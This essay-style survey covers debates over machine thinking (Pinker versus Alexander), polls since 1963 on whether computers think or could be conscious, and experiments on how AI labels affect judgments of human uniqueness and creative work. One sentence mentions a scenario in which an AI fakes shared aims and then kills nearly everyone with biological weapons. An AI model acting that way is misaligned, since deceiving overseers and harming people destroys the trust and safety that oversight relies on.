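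Pinker also argued that Marcus and Davis were not "moving the goalposts" by finding new mistakes in each new model. He said they were testing a scientific hypothesis, that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and that scientists devise more sensitive tests as they learn more rather than relying on a single test fixed in advance. He had other evidence against the hypothesis. GPT-3 needed the equivalent of 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak quite well after three years, and its early output during training was nothing like baby talk.

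This is a good defence of changing the tests if the question is whether models work like people. It doesn't help decide whether they are intelligent, because a machine could be intelligent in a different way, as Pinker said. He also wrote that even if larger models avoided all the mistakes, this would show neither that human language works like GPT nor that "Artificial General Intelligence" was any closer. It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of offering the trophies as a sufficient test and then withdrawing it.

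In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker said that he had opened his introductory course for 25 years by showing that AI lacked common sense, and had been "terrified" that ChatGPT would make that part of the lecture obsolete. It didn't, because when he asked whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., ChatGPT replied that it had no information about noon. He concluded that it didn't grasp basic facts about life and death because no text it was trained on had spelled them out. Later models get such questions right. If ChatGPT's failure was evidence that it had no grasp of the world, its successors' correct answers should count as at least some evidence that they have one.

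Alexander quotes Pinker's line "I doubt it will improve exponentially" from this interview against him, but omits the words that follow, "but it will improve". Pinker also said in the interview that artificial minds could already retrieve and digest large amounts of information better than people. Alexander is therefore unfair to suggest that Pinker expected progress to stop, though he is right that Pinker expected too little. Pinker wrote in 2022 that the models had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, and according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he admitted in the September letter that he had underestimated how capable they would become.

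Pinker was wrong about more than the pace of progress. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles except to show off, because the program extrapolates text, while people use language to express and perceive intentions. Within a few years people were using similar models for both every day. This counts against his explanation, because either a system can do much of what people do with language without representing intentions, or training on text and human ratings has taught the models to represent them.

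His main claim throughout has been that "general intelligence" is not a quantity that a machine can have more and more of. In 2022 he defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He accepts that IQ tests measure something real in people, but compares IQ to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. On his definition, a system that proves a theorem is intelligent at proving theorems. He was already willing to call ChatGPT "an alien intelligence" in 2023, but he denied that it understood the world or was on the way to becoming a mind that could do everything.

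The first of Alexander's two replies is statistical. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at sonnets and at forecasting politics, and he cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores. Researchers have found a similar general factor in the abilities of other animals. But the horsepower comparison already allows for this, because developers usually give a new model more data and computing than the last one, which would raise all its scores together whether or not it had some general faculty.

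Alexander's other reply is an analogy with size. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, argued that no machine can be larger than a person because size has no single meaning. A snake is long but thin, and one person may be taller while another is heavier. Yet anyone can see that a cruise ship is bigger than a person without defining size. Likewise, Alexander writes, GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way".

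The analogy works because the ship is larger by every measure, so it doesn't matter which one we choose. GPT-6 is likewise better than GPT-2 by every measure. Alexander acknowledges that people still do some things better than AI, but he expects that to end if the models keep improving. Pinker said in 2023 that we "probably always will have" devices that exceed people at some challenges and not at others. This disagreement about the future underlies the argument about definitions. Either man could prove right, and by the end of 2026 Pinker's forecast had not failed.

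Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November. It opens with a scenario that Alexander helped write, in which an AI pretends to share human aims and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The machine in this scenario must be able to plan, deceive and carry out its plans, whether or not it understands or feels anything.

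## Surveys of what the public believes

Most people who publish arguments about whether machines think are writers, teachers or computer builders by profession. If everyone else has been willing to say that computers think, the complaint that people keep changing the criteria applies only to a small group.

Pollsters have asked the public about this since at least 1963, though not often and seldom in the same words. The answers suggest that people are reluctant to apply some words to computers but fairly willing to apply others. In 1971 more than three quarters of Canadians denied that computers could think the way humans can, but over a third thought computers could make some important decisions better than people. In a recent American survey, about twice as many people thought AI could never be conscious as thought it could, and a third weren't sure.

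### Lee's two attitudes

In May 1963 Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, conducted an interview survey of 3,000 people chosen to represent the American public. Martin lists some of the statements that respondents could accept or reject, including that computers "can think like a human being thinks", that there is no limit to what these machines can do, that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, and that "electronic brain machines" are strange and frightening.

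Lee described his findings in 1966, in Datamation's *The Social Implications of Information Processing*, and published the study in an academic journal in 1970. He found that most people saw the computer as a beneficial tool that helped businesses, sped up science and was important for sending people into space. He also found an undercurrent of unease about the computer as an "awesome thinking machine", a sort of superbrain that thinks as people do and solves problems that ordinary people can't begin to understand. How strongly someone held one attitude did not predict how strongly they held the other, so the same person could be both excited and uneasy about computers.

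Lee traced the unease to the idea that a machine could do what people had thought only a human mind could do, which they took as a demotion. Fear of losing jobs to automation was not the main cause. This complicates the theory, which Larry Tesler and Pamela McCorduck both favoured, that people deny that machines think in order to protect human uniqueness. Lee's uneasy respondents felt that human uniqueness was under threat because they believed that computers could think. Other people may have avoided the same discomfort by denying that computers could think, but a single survey can't show who they were.

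According to McCorduck, IBM called the computer a "quick moron" because its sales executives feared that customers would find thinking machines threatening. Lee found that some members of the public did, but among educated people, unease was highest in those who had the least to do with computers and almost absent in those who worked with them. IBM's customers may therefore have needed less reassurance than the executives supposed.

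Lee listed the belief he was measuring among "popular misconceptions", together with the idea that computers always give the right answer, and called such ideas false and dangerous. He wrote that people saw the machine and overlooked the programmers whose effort made it work. Howard Aiken had given the same reason for denying that computers think. Lee also chose to describe his results in Datamation without percentages, so readers could not tell whether the undercurrent affected a tenth of the population or nearly half.

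### Canada in 1971

*The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), by the Social Survey Research Centre, is the best early source of percentages on almost the same statement. The Canadian government wanted to know whether people would welcome computer terminals in their homes, and in June 1971 the Centre surveyed 1,030 people across the country. It found that 14 per cent agreed that "computers can think the way humans can", 77 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent had no opinion. Those who disagreed strongly outnumbered those who agreed strongly by eight to one.

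The Centre also asked people to choose between three descriptions of the computer. Sixty per cent described it as a very efficient mathematical machine, 19 per cent as another appliance, and 16 per cent as an intelligent machine. Fewer than half of this last group, or 7 per cent of the whole sample, thought it more intelligent than the average person. The 16 per cent figure probably underestimates how many people would have called computers intelligent, because those who thought them both mathematical and intelligent had to pick one.

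Canadians were much more willing to say that computers have particular abilities than that they think like humans. Thirty-five per cent agreed that computers can make some important decisions better than people, and 53 per cent agreed that there is almost no limit to what computers can do. Even if everyone who believed in human-like thinking also agreed about decisions, at least 21 per cent of the sample must have believed that computers make some important decisions better than people but not that they think like humans.

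McCorduck would say that these people had accepted that computers do most of what thinking involves and refused only to call it thinking, since she was willing to define thinking as making difficult judgements and acting on them. But they could reasonably reply that a table of accident rates can help an insurer make better decisions than an experienced agent would, and nobody says that the table thinks. The phrase "the way humans can" also allowed people to disagree with the statement while believing that computers think in their own way, a possibility Turing raised in 1950, so the 77 per cent includes an unknown number of people who weren't denying that computers think.

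Martin writes that significant numbers of people still saw the computer as an "awesome thinking machine" in surveys from 1963 to 1991, and she blames the newspapers that had called ENIAC a brain. But several of her example statements are about awe rather than thought, including one that computers are so amazing that they "stagger your imagination". In Canada, nearly four times as many people saw almost no limit to what computers could do as believed that computers think like humans. The number of people awed by computers is therefore a poor guide to how many think that computers have minds.

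A statistical analysis by the Social Survey Research Centre also suggests that most Canadians had a mixture of opinions about computers rather than a single picture of what a computer is. The Centre looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer alike, and found seven. The group that described the computer as a "supermachine" accounted for only 4.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and all seven together accounted for 53 per cent.

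Only thirteen per cent of respondents said they had direct contact with a computer, by their own definition of contact. Far more knew computers only through printed matter sent to their homes, especially bills. The Centre concluded that people were responding to the computer as a symbol of rapid change and knew little about how it worked.

### Hammers, lathes and reflection

Between 1971 and 1991 researchers ran several more surveys of attitudes to computers, mostly about jobs, privacy and education. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reported how 843 people in the United States and Germany responded to 17 statements. None of the statements was about thinking, and the closest was "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe". According to the table of results in Creative Computing, the magazine that ran the survey, 73 per cent of adults agreed with it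 and 15 per cent disagreed. Among young people, 61 per cent agreed and 23 per cent disagreed.

Young people were also much less likely to agree that computers are best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks (57 per cent, against 80 per cent of adults). Creative Computing took this to mean that they saw the computer in much broader roles. The difference may be an early sign of a generation with a higher opinion of what computers can do, but their views on which tasks suit computers don't show whether they thought computers had minds.

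The survey is a weak guide to the general public. A third of the respondents had some training or experience in computing, at a time when that was unusual. Ahl says that 36 per cent were young people or students, but the table counts 543 young people out of 843, or 64 per cent, so he seems to have swapped the two groups. He also gives no separate results for the two countries.

Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, gave 121 students at the University of Illinois a hundred statements about computers, divided into ten subjects. Scores on one subject, cognition, could range from 10 (most favourable to computers) to 70, with a midpoint of 40. The students averaged 42.7, very slightly unfavourable, and women were a little less favourable than men. But at least one of the cognition statements was about whether a computer can increase a person's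 mental abilities, so the score doesn't measure whether students thought computers have mental abilities themselves.

Another of Wagman's statements comes closer to a criterion for thought: "The ability to reflect upon personal experience separates man from computers." But he designed every statement to express an attitude for or against computers. A student who loved programming but doubted that the machine could reflect on its life had no way to show that this doubt was not dislike. Many later critics of sceptics also mistakenly treat a low estimate of what a machine is as a sign of dislike.

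Martin cites two further studies, Morrison (1981) and Turnipseed and Burns (1991), as evidence that people continued to see computers as awesome thinking machines. She gives no percentages for either, so we can't tell from them whether the belief was spreading or fading. Morrison's respondents were Australians, who were also very worried about unemployment, dehumanisation and being controlled by computers. If Martin is right that the belief lasted, a fair number of ordinary people credited computers with thought long before any computer could hold a decent conversation, and in the same decades when AI researchers were complaining about their many critics.

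### From thinking to consciousness

Researchers have recently asked less about whether machines think and more about whether they are or could be conscious. Lucius Caviola and Ali Ladak asked 1,202 people in the United States whether AI could ever become conscious. Caviola reports in Down To Earth that 45 per cent thought it impossible, 23 per cent thought it possible, and the rest were unsure.

The 45 per cent are objecting on principle, as Turing's religious critics did, rather than changing their criteria. People can also reach this view for secular reasons, such as the belief that consciousness needs a living body. Many of these people might still agree that a chatbot thinks, since the question they answered was about experience.

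Caviola is struck by how confident people on both sides sound when they argue about this on social media and in comments on articles. But about a third of the respondents to his own survey had no firm view, and people who are unsure probably post less.

Other surveys of Americans are hard to reconcile with these results. In AIMS, a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, about one adult in five said that some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to feel. Anyone who believes that should also believe that conscious AI is possible, so the two surveys, taken at face value, would leave only about three people in a hundred who think it is possible but doesn't exist yet. That is hard to believe. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), and a majority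 gave it at least some possibility of having experiences.

The form of the question probably explains more of the difference between these surveys than any shift in opinion. Colombatto and Fleming had people place ChatGPT on a scale, so a person who thought it very unlikely to have experiences could choose a point just above the bottom and be counted in the majority. The same person might well choose "impossible" if the only options were "possible", "impossible" and "unsure". Surveys of a public that thinks ChatGPT is rather unlikely to be conscious could therefore lead to headlines that most people think it is conscious, or that most people don't.

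The table sets out the clearest results. The last column includes people who were unsure, had no opinion or gave a neutral answer.

| Source | People asked | Statement or question | Yes or agree | No or disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Survey Research Centre | 1,030 Canadians, 1971 | Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| Social Survey Research Centre | The same | Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% | 15% |
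| Creative Computing | 300 adults in the US and Germany, 1975 | Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe | 73% | 15% | 13% |
| Creative Computing | 543 young people in the same survey | The same | 61% | 23% | 15% |
| Down To Earth | 1,202 people in the US, recent | Could future AI ever become conscious? | 23% | 45% | 32% |

Nobody seems to have asked experts and the public the same question in these surveys, so we can't tell which group is more reluctant. The 2022 survey of language researchers, who split almost evenly, was about understanding. Experts also disagree about consciousness. Caviola mentions the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks it unlikely to emerge from computation, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks AI could be conscious in principle and sees a small chance that current systems already are.

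### Who credits machines with more

Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in autumn 2024 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. They used a common distinction in psychology between agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far AI can "plan and do things on purpose" and how far it has "the capacity to feel emotions, sensations, and drives", then rated humans in the same way.

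AI averaged 4.6 for agency and 2.7 for experience, against 8.4 and 8.7 for humans. Adolescents were therefore much more willing to say that AI plans than that it feels. But they disagreed a lot. At least half gave AI a 0 or 1 for experience, so the average of 2.7 depends on a minority who rated it much higher. Agency ratings were spread slightly more widely than if equal numbers had chosen each point on the scale. There was hardly a typical opinion of AI's agency, so it would be misleading to say that adolescents think AI has about half the agency of a person.

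People who used AI more attributed more agency and experience to it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of use was associated with ratings about 0.7 of a point higher for agency and 0.9 of a point higher for experience. But use accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in agency ratings and 7 per cent in experience ratings. A general tendency to see minds in things, which Pan and colleagues measured with questions such as to what extent the wind has intentions, predicted the ratings much better. Their measure of use was also broad, and included activities that are unlikely to make people think AI has feelings, such as unlocking a phone with one's face.

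Colombatto and Fleming likewise found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Neither study shows that using AI changes what people believe about it because, as Pan and colleagues point out, people who already see AI as having a mind may be more eager to use it.

In the 1960s, by contrast, contact with computers seemed to make people less likely to think of them as human. The psychologist Ulric Neisser studied about 60 users of a computer system at MIT and found a marked absence of anthropomorphic notions about it, according to Lee's article in Datamation. Lee's own respondents were also less uneasy about computers the closer they were to the world of computing. Neisser concluded that the anxiety would fade as people got used to the machines.

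Lee wasn't so sure. He expected the number of users to grow rapidly, and thought that people without technical training might react differently to adaptive programs they could talk to. This was a good guess in 1966, the year Weizenbaum described ELIZA. Neisser's users had mostly seen computers follow instructions exactly, even when the instructions were wrong, whereas chatbot users see answers to questions about their homework or their divorce and none of the engineering. The effect of familiarity may therefore depend on which part of the machine people know, although a 1960s study of users at MIT and a 2024 study of American teenagers differ in too many other ways to prove it.

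Among the adolescents, older ones saw a smaller gap between humans and AI because they rated humans lower than younger ones did. The two groups rated AI the same. Looking only at the size of the gap, a reader could wrongly conclude that the older adolescents thought more highly of AI.

In Canada in 1971, only 10 per cent of professionals and managers chose "intelligent machine" as the best description of a computer, against 19 per cent of other office workers and 17 per cent of manual workers. The Social Survey Research Centre found that some French-speaking Canadians saw the computer as a "machine idéale" (ideal machine) or "la savante" (the learned one). It also found that people in Montreal knew markedly less about computers than people in Toronto, so this image is as likely to reflect a difference in information as in culture.

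### What people mean by their answers

People who agree that a computer thinks may believe different things. Some might attribute feelings and purposes to their computer, as they would to an animal, though Charlton (2006), in *How Human Is Your Computer?*, considers this an unrealistic account of adults. Others, he suggests, see the computer as having human-like characteristics but don't believe that it is sentient. Both groups could agree with Lee's statement that computers think like a human being, and so could someone who means only that computers get the right answer to problems that people have to think about.

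People also differ in what they understand by AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Twenty-nine per cent mentioned chatbots and 8 per cent robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Others thought of generated images, search engines or technology in general. If a pollster asked these people whether AI thinks, some would have in mind a program they had used and others a film. Just over half of the adults didn't use chatbots, so many would still be judging from hearsay, as most of Lee's respondents did in 1963.

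Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree with statements are also subject to agreement bias, because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, especially if they haven't thought about it before. This exaggerates belief when the statement is that computers think, and scepticism when the statement is that computers are just like a hammer. It can't explain why 77 per cent of Canadians disagreed that computers think the way humans can, and if anything the 14 per cent who agreed is too high. But it makes the 73 per cent who agreed with the hammer statement weaker evidence of scepticism. Wagman dealt with the problem by pairing each favourable statement with its converse, so that a student who agreed with everything would score in the middle.

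Trends are hard to find, mainly because researchers have rarely repeated a question. Ahl could compare attitudes to the use of computers for credit ratings in 1975 with those in a 1971 survey by AFIPS, a federation of computing societies, and Time magazine, because the wording was similar. Approval had fallen from 75 to 64 per cent, but the samples were so different that even this may mean little. The 14 per cent of Canadians who thought in 1971 that computers think like humans can't be compared in this way with the 23 per cent of Americans who recently thought that AI could be conscious, because the country, the machine and the mental capacity are all different. Pew has asked Americans every year since 2022 how much they have heard about AI, and the share answering "a lot" has risen from 26 to 48 per cent. But even this question changed in 2026, when Pew dropped a short introduction to it.

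A trend in the share of people who say that computers think would not reveal their criteria. If the share stayed at 14 per cent for fifty years while computers learned to play chess, translate and prove theorems, people might have kept raising the standard, or they might never have cared about those abilities. To tell the difference, a pollster would have to ask people what a machine must do before they would say it thinks, then ask the same people again once a machine had done it. Testing Turing's forecast about everyday usage would require a different question, because someone who privately disagrees that machines think but no longer bothers to object would fit his forecast, yet count against machine thought in all of these surveys.

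## Experiments on intuition, human distinctiveness and labels

Polls can show that most people deny that computers think, but experiments can get closer to the reasons because researchers control what participants read or see before they answer.

Psychologists have used this method to test something like Larry Tesler's guess that people change what they value to keep humans special. The results partly support it. People who have just read about advances in AI put more weight on human attributes that machines seem to lack, but in the best-known experiments they put no less weight on logic and language, which machines have acquired. In most of these experiments, participants judged what is essential to being human or how good a poem is, not whether a machine thinks.

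### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a robot designed to be sociable. Each respondent chose a mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and judged all 78 pairs on it. One question was whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain.

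The researchers then looked for capacities on which the same characters tended to rank high. The 18 capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents saw God as having a lot of agency but little experience. According to *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a paper on how people feel about eating a moving gelatine object, they placed the robot below adult humans on both, and much further below on experience.

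People distinguish planning from feeling in other cases too, so someone can say that a machine plans but doesn't feel without making a special exception for machines. The American adolescents whom Pan and colleagues surveyed made this distinction when they rated AI higher for agency than for experience.

However, people tended to credit the characters they considered good at thinking with both agency and feeling. Gray, Gray and Wegner report in their *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) that planning correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.55 with experience, while thought correlated 0.73 with agency and 0.68 with experience. Someone who believes that a machine plans very well but feels nothing may find it hard to say whether it thinks, and may say no because it lacks feelings, whatever it can do. This would fit Krašovec's suggestion that people tie intelligence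 to awareness.

The figures for thought could also reflect the choice of characters. Eleven of the 13 were people or animals, alive or dead, and among living things those that plan more usually seem to feel more too. One factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and the second for only 8 per cent, so the distinction between agency and experience depends heavily on unusual characters such as God. Kismet was also the only machine, and its description mentioned facial expressions and "vocal babbles" but no problems it could solve. A chess computer might have scored higher for agency. Because people only compared characters with one another, the ratings don't show whether they thought Kismet had any mind at all.

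When Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, they tended to choose the one with more agency. When asked which would be more painful to harm, people tended to choose the one with more experience. This suggests that people might blame a machine that had agency but no experience, and see no need to be kind to it.

### What people value after reading about AI

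Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, began their research after AlphaGo's victories. They had noticed that people who discussed such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Monin also remembered people repeating that AI wasn't real intelligence, only mimicry and pattern matching, as Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* Pamela McCorduck had complained about almost the same response in 1979. Santoro and Monin tested a version of her complaint in five studies, published in 2023, with 5,111 participants.

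They began with a list of 20 human attributes, ten of which they thought people share with AI.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
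| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the list, the researchers asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI are of each of the 20 attributes. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

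Santoro and Monin had also predicted that the AI article would lower the ratings of the shared attributes, but it didn't. Santoro told Simmons that machines may now be better than people at logic, but participants considered logic as much a part of being human as before.

Santoro and Monin used the other studies to test alternative explanations, checking whether reading about any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect and whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, just mentioning that AI was advancing raised the ratings.

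Logic and language were not rated as less essential to being human after people read about AI. This is strong evidence against the version of the theory in which people protect human uniqueness by playing down whatever machines learn to do, especially as the researchers had predicted a fall. It also counts against the explanation that people simply took "essential to being human" to mean "different from the thing I just read about". Trees have neither logic nor love, while AI has only logic, so people who read the question that way should also have rated logic lower after the AI article than after the one about trees.

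The result is less of a problem for a theory on which people add new requirements and keep the old ones. Someone who used to think logic was enough, and now requires both logic and love, has raised the standard without valuing logic any less. Santoro and Monin found that people rated some of the 20 attributes as more essential, but they didn't ask what would be enough.

Santoro and Monin call their finding "the AI Effect", which is easily confused with the AI effect that AI researchers complain about. Their participants rated what is essential to being human, and a person can decide that love matters more to being human without changing any view about what thinking requires. Participants hadn't set a criterion for machine thought, so they couldn't have changed one. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin compare the change to the way pocket calculators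 made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence. That comparison fits the AI researchers' meaning much better than it fits the experiment's results, because participants didn't come to see logic as less essential to being human.

### How large and how reliable the change is

Monin describes the increase as a "bump", and neither Simmons nor the summary for SPSP gives its size. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of roughly a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) would be statistically significant. The change could therefore be real but far too small to notice in any one person. People also answered only minutes after reading an article, so the change may have faded within hours.

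The study took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by advances in AI. The list of attributes is also dated. Many people would now say that a chatbot has a personality and some sense of humour, so repeating the experiment could be a good test of the theory. If people value whatever machines lack, reading about AI should still make love seem more essential to being human, but should no longer have that effect for humour.

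These studies draw on social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to differ from others. When a rival group catches up on one measure, people may compensate by caring more about another. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) had already applied this idea to machines in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, starting from the defeat of a human Go champion. They proposed that people who feel less distinctive in one area come to value "alternative" human attributes.

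Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, reached a different result in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had achieved high scores for agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner were still in their infancy, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities from Gray and colleagues' agency list from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about the advanced robots, 5.20 among those who had read about the less advanced ones and 5.01 in the control group. The difference between the first two groups was similar in the second experiment (4.85 against 5.27). Xu and colleagues concluded that people play down agency as part of being human when robots seem to have a lot of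 it.

Unlike participants in the earlier studies, these people seemed to rate an ability as less essential once machines had acquired it. However, they did not rate feelings as more essential. In the second experiment, feelings averaged 6.12 after the text on impressive robots and 6.19 after the text on feeble ones. This is roughly the opposite of Santoro and Monin's pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that ratings for feelings stayed high because both groups had robots in mind. They also suggest that earlier studies found no drop in ratings for machine abilities because they asked about abilities that people have long expected of machines, such as computing and detecting sounds. The second suggestion is only partly convincing, since Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic. Both lists included memory, communication and morality, but Santoro and Monin counted morality as distinctive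 to humans, whereas Xu and colleagues counted it as agency.

A simpler explanation is the rating scale, on which participants indicated whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots. A person who learns that robots are now good at planning has a reason to give a rating closer to the middle without thinking planning any less important for humans. The averages stayed above the midpoint of 4 in every group, so people still considered agency more essential for humans. Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone, so their result is the better guide to whether people had lowered their opinion of logic.

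Xu and colleagues also measured how much people felt that robots threatened human distinctiveness, and found that those who had read about impressive robots scored much higher. But the three statements they used were about whether the differences between humans and machines are becoming flimsy or blurred, and a robot enthusiast could agree with all three. The measure also accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on the agency ratings. This is weak evidence for a defensive motive, since people may change their views simply from learning something about robots.

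*Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, by the developmental psychologist who blogs as pilyoung, describes an experiment in which Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone asked 133 people about their minds before and after showing them ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions. Afterwards, participants rated their own ability to act and to feel more highly, but rated the human mind as less unique in both respects. Their higher opinion of themselves looks defensive, but their lower opinion of human uniqueness is a concession that people determined to keep humans special wouldn't be expected to make. The study is weak evidence on its own, because it had few participants and asked them the same questions twice. Still, it is evidence against the claim that people always respond to a capable machine by finding a new way in which humans are special.

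### The same work under a different label

People also rate identical work differently depending on whether they believe a person or a machine made it. Raj and colleagues ran sixteen online experiments on this with creative writing. In one from March 2023, 1,342 Americans each read a poem by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that ChatGPT had written it and others that "a poet" had. On average, those told it was by ChatGPT enjoyed the poem less and considered it less creative and lower in quality.

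The word "poet" implies some skill, so this comparison may exaggerate the penalty for being a machine. Later experiments described the supposed human author only as "a participant in a prior study". One of these, on poems and stories, found a reliable penalty only for enjoyment. Another, with 2,753 readers and stories from a newer model, found a penalty in all three ratings. In a further experiment, readers penalised the AI less, at least for creativity and enjoyment, when the story was about aliens rather than people.

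The words were the same under both labels, so these differences can't be due to how well AI writes. Raj made this point in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, adding that the research "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

The differences also don't show what readers believe about machine thought. Enjoyment and quality are value judgments. Creativity is closer to thinking, because calling a poem creative can describe how its author came up with it. But readers who believed that an AI had written a story also believed that it had taken less effort and was less authentic. When Raj and colleagues controlled statistically for either belief, the penalty disappeared. The readers were right about effort, since ChatGPT writes a poem in seconds, and valuing work more for the effort behind it need not be a prejudice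 against machines.

Other label effects are harder to defend. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes Alwin de Rooij's analysis of nearly 200 effect sizes from earlier studies. Knowing that AI had generated an image changed how people interpreted it. It also changed how they perceived the image's colour and brightness, even though the effort that goes into a picture may affect its worth but not how bright it is.

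According to the same article, Kobe Millet and colleagues found that the penalty for AI art was larger among people with "anthropocentric creativity beliefs", meaning the belief that only humans can be creative. People who held this belief strongly also felt less awe at AI art. Anyone who believes that only humans can be creative has to say that a machine's picture isn't creative, so the low ratings don't by themselves show a wish to keep humans special. To show that these people were protecting human uniqueness, Millet and colleagues would also have to find out why they held the belief.

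### When nobody says who made it

In most studies of labels, researchers tell participants who made a work, but outside the laboratory people often have to guess. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test that Scott Alexander ran on his blog in 2024. Alexander showed 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and asked readers which ones a human had made and which was their favourite. The median respondent got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

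People tended to believe that a human had made the picture they liked best. The 9,152 respondents who judged their own favourite called it human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent for everyone else judging the same pictures. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, Chen, Zhu and Zheng estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 50 pictures and about as large for AI pictures as for human ones.

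Even the respondents who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent among those who most liked it. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture as their favourite and thought a human had made it.

One possible explanation is that people treat being moved by a picture as evidence that somebody with feelings and intentions made it. If so, they do use a criterion for a mind, and machines often meet it, but people stop crediting the artist with a mind when they learn it was a machine. The data are also consistent with people liking a picture more because they already believe a human made it. Respondents named their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so the order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right.

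A reanalysis of an older poetry experiment offers limited evidence on whether people infer a mind from good work, because its 230 participants rated each poem before guessing who had written it. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that the author was human. They also rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Participants may have wanted their guesses to be consistent with their ratings, however, and a guess about who wrote a poem is not a judgment about whether machines think. If people do infer a mind from good work, a low rating under an AI label may come from knowing that the artist was an AI rather than from anything in the work.

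### Authenticity as a new condition for creativity

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, studied the people who make creative work rather than its audiences. In three experiments with 651 people in the US and Britain, people felt less authentic and less motivated about creative work done with AI than about work done without it, and felt more guilt, shame and disgust. They also saw less of their own love in the work, which partly explained the lower authenticity even after the researchers controlled for effort and quality. These feelings aren't judgments about machines, since a man might feel just as guilty about a love poem if a talented friend had written half of it, without doubting that his friend could think.

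However, their review of earlier research describes experts changing the criteria for creativity. Psychologists have long defined creativity as producing something both original and effective, as Runco and Jaeger set out in 2012. Carson and colleagues write that current AI models can meet both conditions, and that researchers are now revising the definition in a way that separates human creativity from AI creativity. They cite Runco's 2025 proposal to add authenticity to the definition.

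This meets most of the conditions for evasion. The definition was published before machines satisfied it, and a definition is normally meant to be sufficient. After machines satisfied it, one of the same researchers asked for something more. It isn't clear that anyone had found a reason to think the old definition was bad, other than that machines met it.

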